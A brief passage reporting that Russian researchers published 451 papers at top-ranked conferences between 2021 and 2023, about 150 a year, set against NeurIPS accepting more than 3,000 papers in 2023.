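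Russian researchers publish a small share of the papers at the leading conferences. By an official count, they published 451 papers at top-ranked conferences between 2021 and 2023, about 150 a year. NeurIPS, one such conference, accepted more than 3,000 papers in 2023.
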